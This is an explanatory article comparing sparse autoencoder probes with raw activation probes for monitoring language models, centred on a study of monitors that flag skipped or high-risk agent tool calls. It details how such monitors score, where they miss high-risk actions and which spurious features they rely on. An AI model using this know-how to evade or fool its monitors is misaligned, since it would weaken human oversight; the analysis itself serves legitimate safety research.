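# Sparse autoencoder features for monitoring language models: a better classifier, or an easier one to inspect?

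## Reading a model's activations, with and without a sparse autoencoder

Activation monitoring supervises a language model through its internal state, while most other methods use the text it produces. As the model works on a request, a much smaller program reads some of the numbers inside it, called activations, and estimates the probability of trouble, such as a harmful request or a risky action the model is about to take. Engineers can build this monitor directly on the activations. They can also first use a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to translate the activations into a much longer list of "features" that a person should be able to read. In several comparisons this translation made monitors less accurate, but some researchers now recommend SAEs because they let an operator look up what a warning is based on.

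### From activation to warning

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has a vector of numbers, its activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer takes this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, write the vector after layer ℓ as a running sum:

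h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added)

Here h_0 stands for the token as it enters the first layer, and the running sum is usually called the residual stream. For each token, it is a list of numbers with no predefined meanings. Its width is fixed for a given model, at 3,584 numbers per token in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 5,120 in the larger Qwen2.5-32B.

A linear probe reduces the vector to a single probability. It multiplies each coordinate of the activation h by a weight, sums the products, adds an offset b, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

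p = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score s of 0 gives p = 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The operator chooses a threshold, often 0.5, and the monitor raises a warning when p exceeds it. The weights come from logistic regression on labelled examples, and a few hundred can be enough. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on 450 prompts. The probe is a flat boundary through activation space. Only movement along w changes the score, so two activations can differ greatly in other directions and still get the same p.

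The model produces one activation per token, but a warning usually concerns a whole prompt. Designers therefore pool the activations, combining the values of many tokens into one by taking the mean or the maximum. Tsatsos averages over the last eight tokens of the prompt. A classifier trained directly on activations is called a raw probe.

Researchers first used probes to find out what information is stored where in a frozen model, and only later to monitor models for safety, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts. Probes are attractive largely because they take little compute, since the model has to compute its activations anyway and a probe adds little more than one vector multiplication. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses linear probes for this reason in its filters against jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards). It smooths the probes'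 scores over consecutive tokens so that an extreme score on one token doesn't get the whole reply flagged.

An accurate probe shows that the activation contains enough information to predict the label, but not whether the model uses that information. It also does little to help an operator understand an alarm, because the only explanation is a list of weights on several thousand unnamed coordinates.

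### Why single neurons were thought hard to read

Researchers tried to remedy this by naming the coordinates, but often failed when the coordinates were neurons, the individual units of a network's layers. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this, which respond to unrelated things, are called polysemantic. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) points to a suspected cause called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. It does this by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, meaning its own mixture of neurons. The mixtures seldom interfere with each other as long as few features are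 present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) produced superposition in small artificial networks and describes it as likely in real ones, with much less confidence about the details of the geometry.

Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron switches on only for A, the network predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron switches on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training minimises loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to both A and B, even though superposition is impossible with only one neuron.

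Researchers have since become slightly less pessimistic about interpreting neurons. Barez and colleagues cite recent findings that the wide inner layer of a transformer's MLP blocks, which transform each token's vector separately, is more interpretable as it stands. If that holds up widely, it would weaken part of the original case for SAEs.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE is an attempt to undo the mixing. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation h into a long vector f of feature activations, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from f:

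f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, or a relative of it (it is not the sigmoid of the probe). Each entry of f measures how strongly one feature is present. Each column of W_dec holds the direction that the feature contributes to the reconstruction ĥ. There are many more features than coordinates in h, and for any one token nearly all of them should be zero. Training pursues both aims at once by minimising

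‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term penalises the reconstruction error, the part of h that the SAE fails to rebuild, and the second penalises the total amount of feature activity. λ sets the weight of the second penalty relative to the first. A high λ gives few active features but loses information, while a low λ rebuilds h well but uses so many features that the list becomes hard to read (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*).

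Dictionary sizes vary a good deal. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 features, and did most of their analysis on a dictionary of 4,096. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, aiming for 80 or 160 active features per token. With 80 active, roughly one in 800 features in the larger dictionary is active on each token.

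In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that the training objective rewards only faithful reconstruction and sparsity. It has no term for whether people can understand the resulting features or whether those features relate to harm, so any match between a feature and a particular concept must be tested separately.

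### How a feature gets its label

A newly trained feature has an index number but no label. Shu and colleagues describe two common ways to label it. The first is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and summarise what they share. Researchers now often use another language model to write the summary. The second is to list the words whose probability the feature's direction raises most. In one example from Shu and colleagues, a feature was strongly active on a passage about cooking starch, and its direction favoured "food", "foods", "consumer" and "products". The two methods suggest roughly the same label for this feature, but they may not for others.

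Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script that shows how much a short label can leave out. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises to 98% when the activation is above 5 and falls to 25% when the feature is barely active, so an operator who reads "Arabic script" next to a weak activation would more often than not be looking at something else. The feature also doesn't activate on some instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature activates instead.

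Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature's label as a hypothesis. They consider it weakly supported if it rests only on selected top examples, and moderately supported if it predicts when the feature will be on or off in unseen texts. Stronger support also requires tests on difficult near-misses and evidence that the label distinguishes the feature from closely related ones.

### The SAE probe

An SAE probe is the same classifier as before, trained on features in place of activations:

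p = sigmoid(v·f + c)

The score is again a sum, but each term now belongs to a feature that may have a label. A feature with activation 3 and weight 0.8 adds 2.4 to the score, and an operator can rank the features behind a warning by how much each one added. Developers often keep only the few hundred or few thousand features that best separate the classes.

They can also run an ablation, which means setting chosen features to zero to see what changes. If the probe's weights stay fixed, they can calculate the effect on the score directly. Removing the feature in the example lowers it by exactly 2.4. This kind of ablation tests only the monitor. To learn whether the language model itself relies on the feature, an experimenter has to change the activation inside the model and watch its behaviour.

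### Tests, transfer and scores

A held-out test uses unseen examples from the same distribution as the probe's training data. Zero-shot transfer is a harder test that applies the probe to a different dataset without retraining it or changing its threshold. The gap between the two results can be large even for a simple raw probe. Tsatsos trained such a probe on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words ("kill a Python process" and "kill a person"). At a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the probe caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, an independent benchmark, depending on the model.

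The phrase "works across backbones" needs similar care. A backbone is the language model whose activations the monitor takes as input, and the phrase has two meanings:

- Researchers repeat a recipe on several models, training new probes each time. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, did this with two models, using a different set of SAEs for each.
- Researchers carry one trained monitor, unchanged, from one model to another. Tsatsos did this with raw probes, moving each from a base model to two successors trained from it.

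Success with a recipe is evidence that the method is general, but the owner of a new model still has to collect labels and train again. Reusing an existing monitor avoids that work, but it is possible only under narrow conditions. A probe with 3,584 weights, for example, cannot be applied to an activation of 5,120 numbers. An SAE monitor also needs a dictionary that suits the new model. Tsatsos reports earlier work by Kissane and colleagues in which an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as an SAE trained for it, while the same transfer on Gemma v1 2B gave poor reconstructions.

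Three measures recur in the comparisons. Accuracy alone is not enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous. A "monitor" that always answers "harmless" is right 90% of the time. This is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. A second monitor catches 6 of the dangerous actions, misses 4 and raises 6 false alarms. Its 10 mistakes also give it 90% accuracy, though it is clearly more useful.

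The two monitors differ in macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each class, weighted equally however rare the class is. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the monitor's verdicts for that class that are right) and recall (the share of the class that it finds). For the dangerous class, the second monitor has a precision of 6/12 and a recall of 6/10, which gives an F1 of 0.55. Its F1 for the harmless class is 0.94, so its macro-F1 is 0.74. The monitor that never warns scores 0.95 on the harmless class and 0 on the dangerous one, so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

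AUROC, which many papers shorten to AUC, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous action gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The example contains 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of one dangerous and one harmless action, and if the dangerous action scores higher in 810 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Random guessing gives 0.5. A monitor can have a perfect AUROC and still miss every dangerous action if all its scores lie below the alarm threshold.

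### Two claims for SAE probes

The classification claim is that SAE probes predict better than probes on raw activations. A fair comparison of test scores can settle this. Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for the comparison to include a supervised probe on the original activations with access to the same information, since an SAE probe can easily look good against a weak baseline.

The observability claim is that SAE features let an operator see what inside the model a warning is based on. Tatsat and Shater make this claim most plainly in their study of a monitor for AI agents. They concede that raw probes did better on held-out data, but keep the SAE because it "changes the type of evidence available to the operator". For this reason, a monitor could be the right choice even if it classifies less well. That requires four things to be true, and the later evidence is relevant to each separately.

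How much lost accuracy is tolerable depends on how much harm a missed case would do. Using a raw probe to raise the alarm and an SAE probe to explain it would avoid the loss, but the features would then explain the SAE probe's score rather than the raw probe's.

The features also have to accurately explain the warning. The sum v·f + c guarantees that they account for the probe's score, but it guarantees nothing about the labels. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a useful predictor need not correspond to any variable the model uses.

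Showing people the features is useful only if it helps them catch more real faults, dismiss more false alarms or find causes sooner. A label such as "passwords and authentication" beside an alert may help an investigator, but a wrong label may send them to the wrong place with added confidence. Only a study of people doing the work can show whether labels help more often than they mislead.

Finally, preferring a sparse autoencoder because it is easier to inspect makes sense only if no simpler method shows as much. A classifier that counts words or short strings of letters has readable weights and needs no access to the model. The best text-only classifier that Tsatsos tried scored 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC below the raw probes on XSTest, but only 0.03 below them on OR-Bench for Llama-3.1-8B.

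## A monitor of AI agents' tool calls, tested on two models

Tatsat and Shater, who work in quantitative analytics at the bank Barclays, built their monitor for AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps. At each step, an agent either answers from what it already has or calls a tool, an outside function such as a market-data lookup, a calculator or a program that sends email. Companies often learn of a bad tool call from the logs, after the tool has run. The monitor is meant to warn them earlier, using the activations the model computes just before it acts.

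The monitor consists of two SAE probes. The Tool-Need probe estimates the probability that the current step requires a tool, and the Tool-Risk probe classifies the next tool action as low, medium or high risk. An operator would compare the Tool-Need score with whether the agent plans to call a tool. A high score with no call planned suggests that the agent is skipping a call it needs, and a low score with a call planned suggests a wasted call. Tatsat and Shater propose a pause or human review for skipped calls. For high-risk actions, they propose blocking the action, requesting approval or running it in a sandbox (an isolated environment where it can do no harm). The experiments test only the probes' scores, not these responses.

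### Labels from recorded agent runs

The training data come from Nemotron, an NVIDIA function-calling dataset of recorded multi-step agent runs. Tatsat and Shater split each run into steps and keep only the conversation and tool results up to that point. If the record continues with a tool call, the step counts as requiring a tool. The label therefore describes the recorded run, not what the monitored model would have done in the same position.

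For steps with a tool call, the risk label follows from the tool's name. The scheme covers 968 tools:

- 920 are low risk, mostly searches, lookups and other read-only operations.
- 27 are medium risk, such as writing a file, generating an image or creating a chat room.
- 21 are high risk, such as changing a password, deleting an account, sending an email or executing a shell command.

Tatsat and Shater call this scheme heuristic, and some of its boundaries look arbitrary. For example, a tool named "run-code" is medium risk, while "python_exec" is high risk. A shell command that lists files gets the same tier as one that deletes them, because the tool name is the same.

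Because the labels are based on tool names, a simple lookup table of 968 names would return the right tier every time once the agent has written its call, and the surrounding software could check the table before letting the tool run. *Rogue AI Agents*, a later post by one of the study's authors, mentions that modern agent software can already verify tools and permissions and stop dangerous actions. The Tool-Risk probe can improve on such a table only by warning before the agent has written the call, or by rating tools that aren't in the table.

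### From 32 tokens to a score

The study uses two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B from OpenAI and Gemma 3 27B from Google. For each step, Tatsat and Shater average the activations of the last 32 tokens before the action into one vector per layer, at six layers of GPT-OSS and four of Gemma. They then encode each average with an existing SAE for that layer, although the SAE was trained to reconstruct the activations of single tokens, not averages.

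Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b* (2025), a page on a public website for browsing SAE features, lists SAEs by Andy Arditi with about 131,000 features per layer. The feature numbers in the Barclays study go up to 106,420, which fits SAEs of this size. Six such layers would give the probe about 786,000 candidate features. For Gemma, the study uses SAEs from the Gemma Scope project. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 with SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models.

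Tatsat and Shater join the features of all layers into one long list and keep those that best separate the classes; how many they keep varies from probe to probe. They then fit a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, since many features overlap and the probe could otherwise fit accidents of the training data. The Tool-Need probe gives a single probability by the sigmoid formula. The Tool-Risk probe computes one weighted sum s for each tier and converts the three sums into probabilities:

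p_high = e^(s_high) / (e^(s_low) + e^(s_medium) + e^(s_high))

The formulas for low and medium risk are analogous, and the verdict is the risk level with the highest probability. At one step about Tesla's revenue, the GPT-OSS probe gave probabilities of 0.438 for low, 0.484 for medium and 0.078 for high, so the verdict was narrowly "medium".

### Accuracy on held-out steps

In an appendix, Tatsat and Shater compare these SAE probes with raw probes on the same kind of averaged activations. The raw probes did better on every measure and on both backbones:

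| Held-out Nemotron steps | GPT-OSS, raw | GPT-OSS, SAE | Gemma, raw | Gemma, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-Need accuracy | 81.8% | 75.3% | 81.0% | 71.4% |
| Tool-Need macro-F1 | 0.817 | 0.753 | 0.810 | 0.714 |
| Tool-Risk accuracy | 94.0% | 90.3% | 96.3% | 88.5% |
| Tool-Risk macro-F1 | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.855 | 0.668 |

For GPT-OSS they also publish confusion matrices, which count how often each true answer met each verdict. Scaled to 1,000 steps, about half of which require a tool, the Tool-Need results look like this:

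| Per 1,000 steps, GPT-OSS | Raw probe | SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Needed tools that the probe misses | 95 | 134 |
| False alarms | 88 | 113 |
| All mistakes | 183 | 247 |

The SAE probe thus makes about a third more mistakes, with more misses and more false alarms. A different threshold would not explain this, because moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake while increasing the other.

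Tool-Need is nearly balanced, so always giving the same answer would be right only about 52% of the time, and both probes clearly beat that. Tool-Risk is very unbalanced. Of the 987 steps on which Tatsat and Shater scored the GPT-OSS SAE probe, 876 were low risk, so always answering "low risk" would be right 88.8% of the time. The SAE probe's accuracy was 90.3%, which is 15 more correct answers. On the raw probe's 964 test steps, always answering "low risk" would be right 86.1% of the time, and the raw probe beat that by 7.9 points, or 76 answers. No confusion matrices have been published for Gemma. If its test steps had a mix similar to those used for the GPT-OSS SAE probe, the Gemma SAE probe's 88.5% would be slightly worse than always answering "low risk".

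Always answering "low risk" would give a macro-F1 of 0.31 on these steps. The SAE probe reaches 0.699 because it recognises 49 of the 69 high-risk actions. It rates another 17 (25%) as low risk. These are its more worrying errors, because an operator who relied on the rating would let the actions through without review. The raw probe made this error on 11 of 83 high-risk actions (13%). The counts are small, but high-risk actions are the ones a bank would most want the monitor to catch.

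The comparison is flawed because Tatsat and Shater scored the raw and SAE probes on different sets of steps. For Tool-Need, they scored the raw probe on 1,935 steps and the SAE probe on 1,993. For Tool-Risk, the numbers were 964 and 987, and the smaller set is not a subset of the larger one, because it contains more high-risk actions (83 against 69). Part of the gap between the probes could therefore come from the choice of steps. Chance is unlikely to explain all of it, at least for Tool-Need on GPT-OSS, where the gap is 6.5 points and the standard error for two independent samples of this size is about 1.3 points. The true standard error is probably somewhat larger because steps from the same run resemble each other.

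The Tool-Risk macro-F1 in the study's headline results also differs from the figure in the appendix, although the appendix presents its SAE figures as copied from the main results. For GPT-OSS, the confusion matrix confirms the appendix's figure of 0.699. The SAE probe's F1 scores calculated from that matrix are 0.947 for low risk, 0.440 for medium and 0.710 for high, which average 0.699.

### When the agent skips a tool

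A monitor is most useful on the steps where the agent goes wrong. To test the monitor on such steps, Tatsat and Shater replayed 760 held-out episodes with GPT-OSS as the agent. The agent's main problem was failing to call a tool at all. It skipped the tool on 34.2% of the steps that required one, made an unnecessary call on 7.7% of the steps that didn't, and named the right tool in 90.8% of the calls it made. The SAE Tool-Need probe flagged about 258 of the 343 skipped calls, or roughly 75%.

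Tatsat and Shater don't report how many false warnings an operator would have to read to find those 258 cases, but their other figures allow an estimate. The replay's error rates are consistent with a set of 1,935 steps, of which 1,002 required a tool. GPT-OSS wrongly skipped a tool call on 343 steps and correctly made none on about 861. In the held-out test, the SAE probe wrongly flagged 23.3% of the steps that needed no tool. If that rate also holds for the 861 correct steps, the probe would raise about 200 false warnings on them, and about 56% of all its warnings would be right. A reviewer who picked steps without a call at random would find a skipped call 28% of the time, so the monitor would roughly double the share of reviewed steps that turn out to have one.

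It is less clear what the probe detects on the skipped steps. Tatsat and Shater interpret the score as a signal inside the model that a tool is needed, which the model then fails to act on. But activations also contain a lot of information about the text the model has just processed, so the probe may only have learned what kinds of conversation lead to a tool call in Nemotron. *Rogue AI Agents* raises as an open question whether the probes partly recover evidence already in the text.

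The GPT-OSS SAE probe seems to detect whether the task requires a tool more than whether the agent has decided to call one. It was correct on 74% of all held-out steps that required a tool, and on about 75% of those where the agent skipped the tool. If its score mainly followed the agent's intention to make a call, the second figure should have been much lower. Such a monitor is still useful, but it might not need activations. Comparing it with a classifier trained on the text of the same conversations would show how much the activations add. A comparison with the raw probe can't show this, because that probe also uses activations.

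In one recorded run, a user asks about a series of companies. The score is 0.923 when the user turns to healthcare and senior living, and 0.632 on a request for Johnson & Johnson's earnings dates. It falls to 0.163 and then 0.040 as the run continues with the same request. On the request for Tesla's income statement, the score starts at 0.881 and falls to 0.202. Tatsat and Shater describe the score in this run as rising on steps that need outside data and falling on follow-up steps that don't. The pattern is less clear in a run about buying Bitcoin in instalments, where nine of the 16 scores lie between 0.40 and 0.64. With a threshold of 0.5, the verdict changes twice in the first three steps (0.478, 0.637 and 0.403), although the user's question stays the same.

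### Transfer to a different benchmark

For a zero-shot test, Tatsat and Shater used a benchmark that Patil and colleagues presented in 2025 in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. BFCL tests whether models can call functions correctly, and also whether they refrain from a call when none is appropriate and keep track of a changing situation over several steps. The probes trained on Nemotron ran on a limited selection of BFCL's multi-turn episodes. The table gives the percentage of steps on which each probe agreed with the reference answer:

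| Zero-shot on BFCL | GPT-OSS, raw | GPT-OSS, SAE | Gemma, raw | Gemma, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-Need | 84.7% | 87.6% | 81.9% | 77.7% |
| Tool-Risk | 52.2% | 46.6% | 52.9% | 43.7% |

The raw probes lead in three of the four comparisons. The SAE probe leads by 2.9 points on GPT-OSS Tool-Need, which is the only result in the study that favours SAE features on accuracy.

Whether 87.6% is a good score depends on how many BFCL steps require a tool. Tatsat and Shater don't give this number, but it follows from the error rates they report for the agents themselves. Let t be the share of steps that require a tool. An agent can make a mistake by missing a call on one of these steps or by making an unnecessary call on one of the others, so

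overall error rate = (missed-call rate) × t + (unnecessary-call rate) × (1 − t)

The GPT-OSS agent agreed with the reference on 83.6% of steps, an overall error rate of 16.4%. It missed 10.8% of the necessary calls and made an unnecessary call on 56.3% of the steps that needed none:

0.164 = 0.108t + 0.563(1 − t)

0.455t = 0.399

t ≈ 0.877

The Gemma agent had an overall error rate of 12.4%, missed 0.2% of the necessary calls and made an unnecessary call on 98.5% of the other steps:

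0.124 = 0.002t + 0.985(1 − t)

0.983t = 0.861

t ≈ 0.876

Although the two agents behaved very differently, both calculations show that about 88% of the steps required a tool. A monitor that always answered "tool needed" would therefore score about 88%, which matches the SAE probe's best result and beats the other three Tool-Need probes in the table. Rounding in the published rates can move the GPT-OSS estimate by about 0.2 points either way, so we can't tell whether the SAE probe is slightly above or below this majority baseline.

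This calculation assumes that the agents' error rates and the comparison of probes cover the same steps. They probably do, or nearly so, because the SAE probes' agreement is almost the same in both. Tatsat and Shater report 87.7% for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma alongside the agents' error rates, and 87.6% and 77.7% in the comparison with raw probes.

The probe scored at the majority baseline, but it may still have learned to recognise some of the steps that need no tool. A confusion matrix or an AUROC for BFCL would show whether it did. The unchanged threshold is also a handicap, because about half of the training steps required a tool and about seven in eight BFCL steps do. Tatsat and Shater conclude that thresholds need recalibrating for a new set of tools. The one result that favours SAE features is too weak to show that they transfer better.

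Tatsat and Shater consider the Tool-Need probe most useful on BFCL for catching omitted calls. This could help with GPT-OSS, which by the estimate above would omit about 95 necessary calls and make about 69 unnecessary ones in 1,000 steps. It would do little for Gemma, which made a call at almost every step and would omit about two necessary calls in 1,000 steps. Gemma's operator would need a monitor that recognises unnecessary calls, and there is no published figure for how often the probe recognises them on BFCL.

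The Tool-Risk probes do much worse on BFCL than on Nemotron. The labels may be part of the reason, since Tatsat and Shater had to use rules of thumb to fit BFCL's tools into the three Nemotron tiers. In one five-step episode about stock trading, the GPT-OSS SAE probe rated every step as high risk, but only placing the order was high risk under the reference labels. Cancelling the order and creating a support ticket were medium risk, while looking up the order and looking up account information were low risk. The probe gave the account lookup a 0.837 probability of being high risk. It may have learned to associate any mention of accounts with danger, since many of the high-risk tools in the training data deal with accounts and passwords. An operator who required approval for every action the probe rated high risk would have interrupted all five steps.

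### What an auditor could do with the labels

The argument for accepting lower accuracy depends on the features beside a warning. Tatsat and Shater publish labels for some of the highest-ranked features of each probe:

| | Tool-Need | Tool-Risk |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | "mathematical expressions, numbers"; "numbers and numerical data"; "legal and formal language"; "numerical values, sequences"; "coordinates, measurements" | "password generation / programming"; "notable figures, formal declarations"; "motivation / overcoming challenges"; "legal / formal policy language"; "coordinates, measurements, data" |
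| Gemma | "punctuation, numbers, list sequences"; "numerical data: quantities, years"; "high-freq common words, punctuation"; "professional training, evaluative terms"; "nouns: projects, systems, structures" | "usernames, passwords, authentication"; "password creation, security management"; "logging in, accounts, authentication"; "password formats and examples"; "password / account security" |

Suppose an auditor receives a warning that the agent is about to skip a tool, and the main feature behind the warning is "numbers and numerical data". The auditor could check whether the agent is estimating a figure it should calculate or look up. That check is sensible, but the auditor could also see from the conversation that the step involves numbers.

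It is hard to think of a similar check for "punctuation, numbers, list sequences" or "high-freq common words, punctuation", but these labels might raise doubts about the monitor. Tool results often contain lists, numbers and a lot of punctuation, so the probe may partly depend on the layout of Nemotron's records. A developer could test this by reformatting the same conversations and seeing whether the scores change. If they did, the features would have helped to find a fault in the monitor before anyone used it on differently formatted data, which would be an advantage over a raw probe. Tatsat and Shater don't report such a test.

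The password labels on Gemma are the most useful of the set. They fit the definition of high risk, and an auditor who saw them could immediately ask which credentials the agent is handling. But the high-risk tier also includes tools that send messages and execute commands, and none of the five labels relates to either. The published lists rank features for the probe as a whole, so an auditor investigating a particular shell command would instead need the features that contributed most on that step.

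The GPT-OSS risk labels are more puzzling. It isn't obvious why "motivation / overcoming challenges" would help predict whether an agent is about to do something dangerous. The label may be wrong, the probe may have picked up an accidental correlation, or the feature may count as evidence of low risk (the lists don't show whether each feature raises or lowers the score). The features for formal language and measurements also appear on both GPT-OSS lists, so an auditor could find the same feature listed as a reason for both a missing call and a risk rating.

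A language model wrote these labels from each feature's top examples. Where possible, Tatsat and Shater compared the labels with Neuronpedia's descriptions, but they treat neither as ground truth. They call the labels "brief interpretability anchors". Lamsiyah and colleagues would rate the support for the labels as weak.

### What happens when features are removed

Tatsat and Shater also used ablation to find out how much the Tool-Need probes depend on their top features. They took ten held-out steps per model, set the highest-ranked features to zero and ran the probe again:

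| Features removed | Verdicts that changed | Average change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, top 5 | 3 of 10 | 0.236 |
| GPT-OSS, top 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.431 |
| GPT-OSS, top 20 | 4 of 10 | 0.384 |
| Gemma, top 50 | 0 of 10 | 0.031 |
| Gemma, top 100 | 0 of 10 | 0.058 |
| Gemma, top 200 | 1 of 10 | 0.146 |

Removing randomly chosen features had a negligible effect. On GPT-OSS, removing 20 features produced a smaller average change than removing 10, presumably because some of the additional features pushed the score in the opposite direction.

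The difference between the models affects how much an auditor could learn from feature labels. Ten features account for much of the GPT-OSS probe's score, and an auditor could look through ten labels. On Gemma, removing 200 features changed only one verdict, so a short list of labels beside a warning would leave out most of what produced it, even if every label were correct. These numbers are rough, however, because there were only ten steps per model. Four changes out of ten are compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 74%.

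The ablation also tests only the probe, not the agent. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge this and leave for future work any experiments that change the model's activations while it generates a call.

### The case for keeping the SAE

Tatsat and Shater call the raw-probe comparison preliminary and the BFCL results mixed, and they don't claim that SAE features are the best basis for classification. They keep the SAE because banks and similar firms have to audit decisions, pass doubtful cases to the right person and find the causes of failures. They argue that a score with a ranked list of features is more useful for this work than a score alone.

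This is a reasonable argument, but Tatsat and Shater don't measure the benefit. They rate the "audit utility" of a raw probe as medium and that of an SAE probe as high, based on their own judgement rather than a test with auditors. One of the advantages they list, finding the layers where the signal is strongest, doesn't require an SAE, because a developer can train a raw probe on each layer and compare the results.

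They also write that the monitoring recipe "transfers across backbones", but they had to train new probes for the second model. They warn that the features may change with a new version of the model or a differently trained SAE. An auditor who had learned which features to trust on one version of an agent might have to relearn this after the next update.

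## Why a sparse autoencoder can lower or raise a probe's accuracy

Raw probes were more accurate in seven of Tatsat and Shater's eight comparisons. This seems to be because an SAE computes its features from the activation alone, so it can preserve or lose the activation's information about a prompt but cannot add any.

In information theory this is the data processing inequality. For a label Y, an activation h and features f computed from h,

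I(Y; f) ≤ I(Y; h)

Here *I* stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applies the inequality to image classifiers. Whether a photograph contains a lion is at most one bit of information, and no later layer can hold more information about the answer than the pixels do.

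An SAE usually loses some of the information in an activation. Suppose the activation has 3,584 numbers and 80 features are active. The values of those features depend on only 80 weighted sums of the activation's coordinates, so the activation can change slightly in at least 3,504 independent directions without changing any feature. If the label depends on one of those directions, no classifier trained on the features can recover that dependence.

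### Information that a linear probe can use

The inequality applies to the best possible classifier, however complicated, which would never need an SAE because it could compute the features itself. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the coordinates it receives, so its accuracy also depends on how those coordinates represent the information.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that takes this into account. They first fix a set V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average prediction loss that any member of V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X. The usable information is the difference:

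I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, processing the data can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the plain text but is almost useless to a reader who can't break the cipher. Decrypting the message greatly increases the usable information without adding any information in the ordinary sense.

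An invented case shows how an SAE could do something similar for a probe. Suppose a model represents two kinds of dangerous request along one coordinate, with password theft at +2, file deletion at −2 and harmless requests at 0. A raw probe's score can only rise or fall steadily along the coordinate, so no choice of weight and offset puts both dangerous kinds above the threshold and harmless requests below it. Two features, f₁ = ReLU(h − 1) and f₂ = ReLU(−h − 1), solve the problem:

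| Request | h | f₁ | f₂ | SAE probe's score, f₁ + f₂ − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password theft | +2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| File deletion | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that, under superposition, a boundary that is flat in the space of concepts can become curved in the smaller space of activations. In their example, 100 of a million concepts are active at once. Recovering them would take about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one, while a typical transformer has 4,096. These figures are rough because the formulas behind them leave constant factors open. They also concern the recovery of every concept, whereas a monitor needs only one label, and a raw probe may well find a direction that works for that label among thousands of coordinates.

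Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, whose weights were all random. The probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% as the image passed through the network's layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. An SAE encoder also computes weighted sums and then applies a ReLU or a similar function. Even a dictionary of meaningless features might therefore help a linear probe, so a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that the features correspond to real concepts.

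The gain is probably smaller for language models, because pixels are much harder for a probe to use than a middle layer's activations. In ResNet-50, a trained image classifier, Alain and Bengio's probes had an error of 99% on the input pixels and 31% on the last layer tested. A monitor on a late layer already benefits from all the nonlinear processing before it, and the SAE adds one more step.

### When labels are scarce

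Features could also help by making the probe's task easier to learn. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proves that the data processing inequality fails for a learner with limited data, so processing an input can make it more informative to such a learner. Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimating usable information from N labeled examples. The bound is tighter for simpler sets of predictors and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

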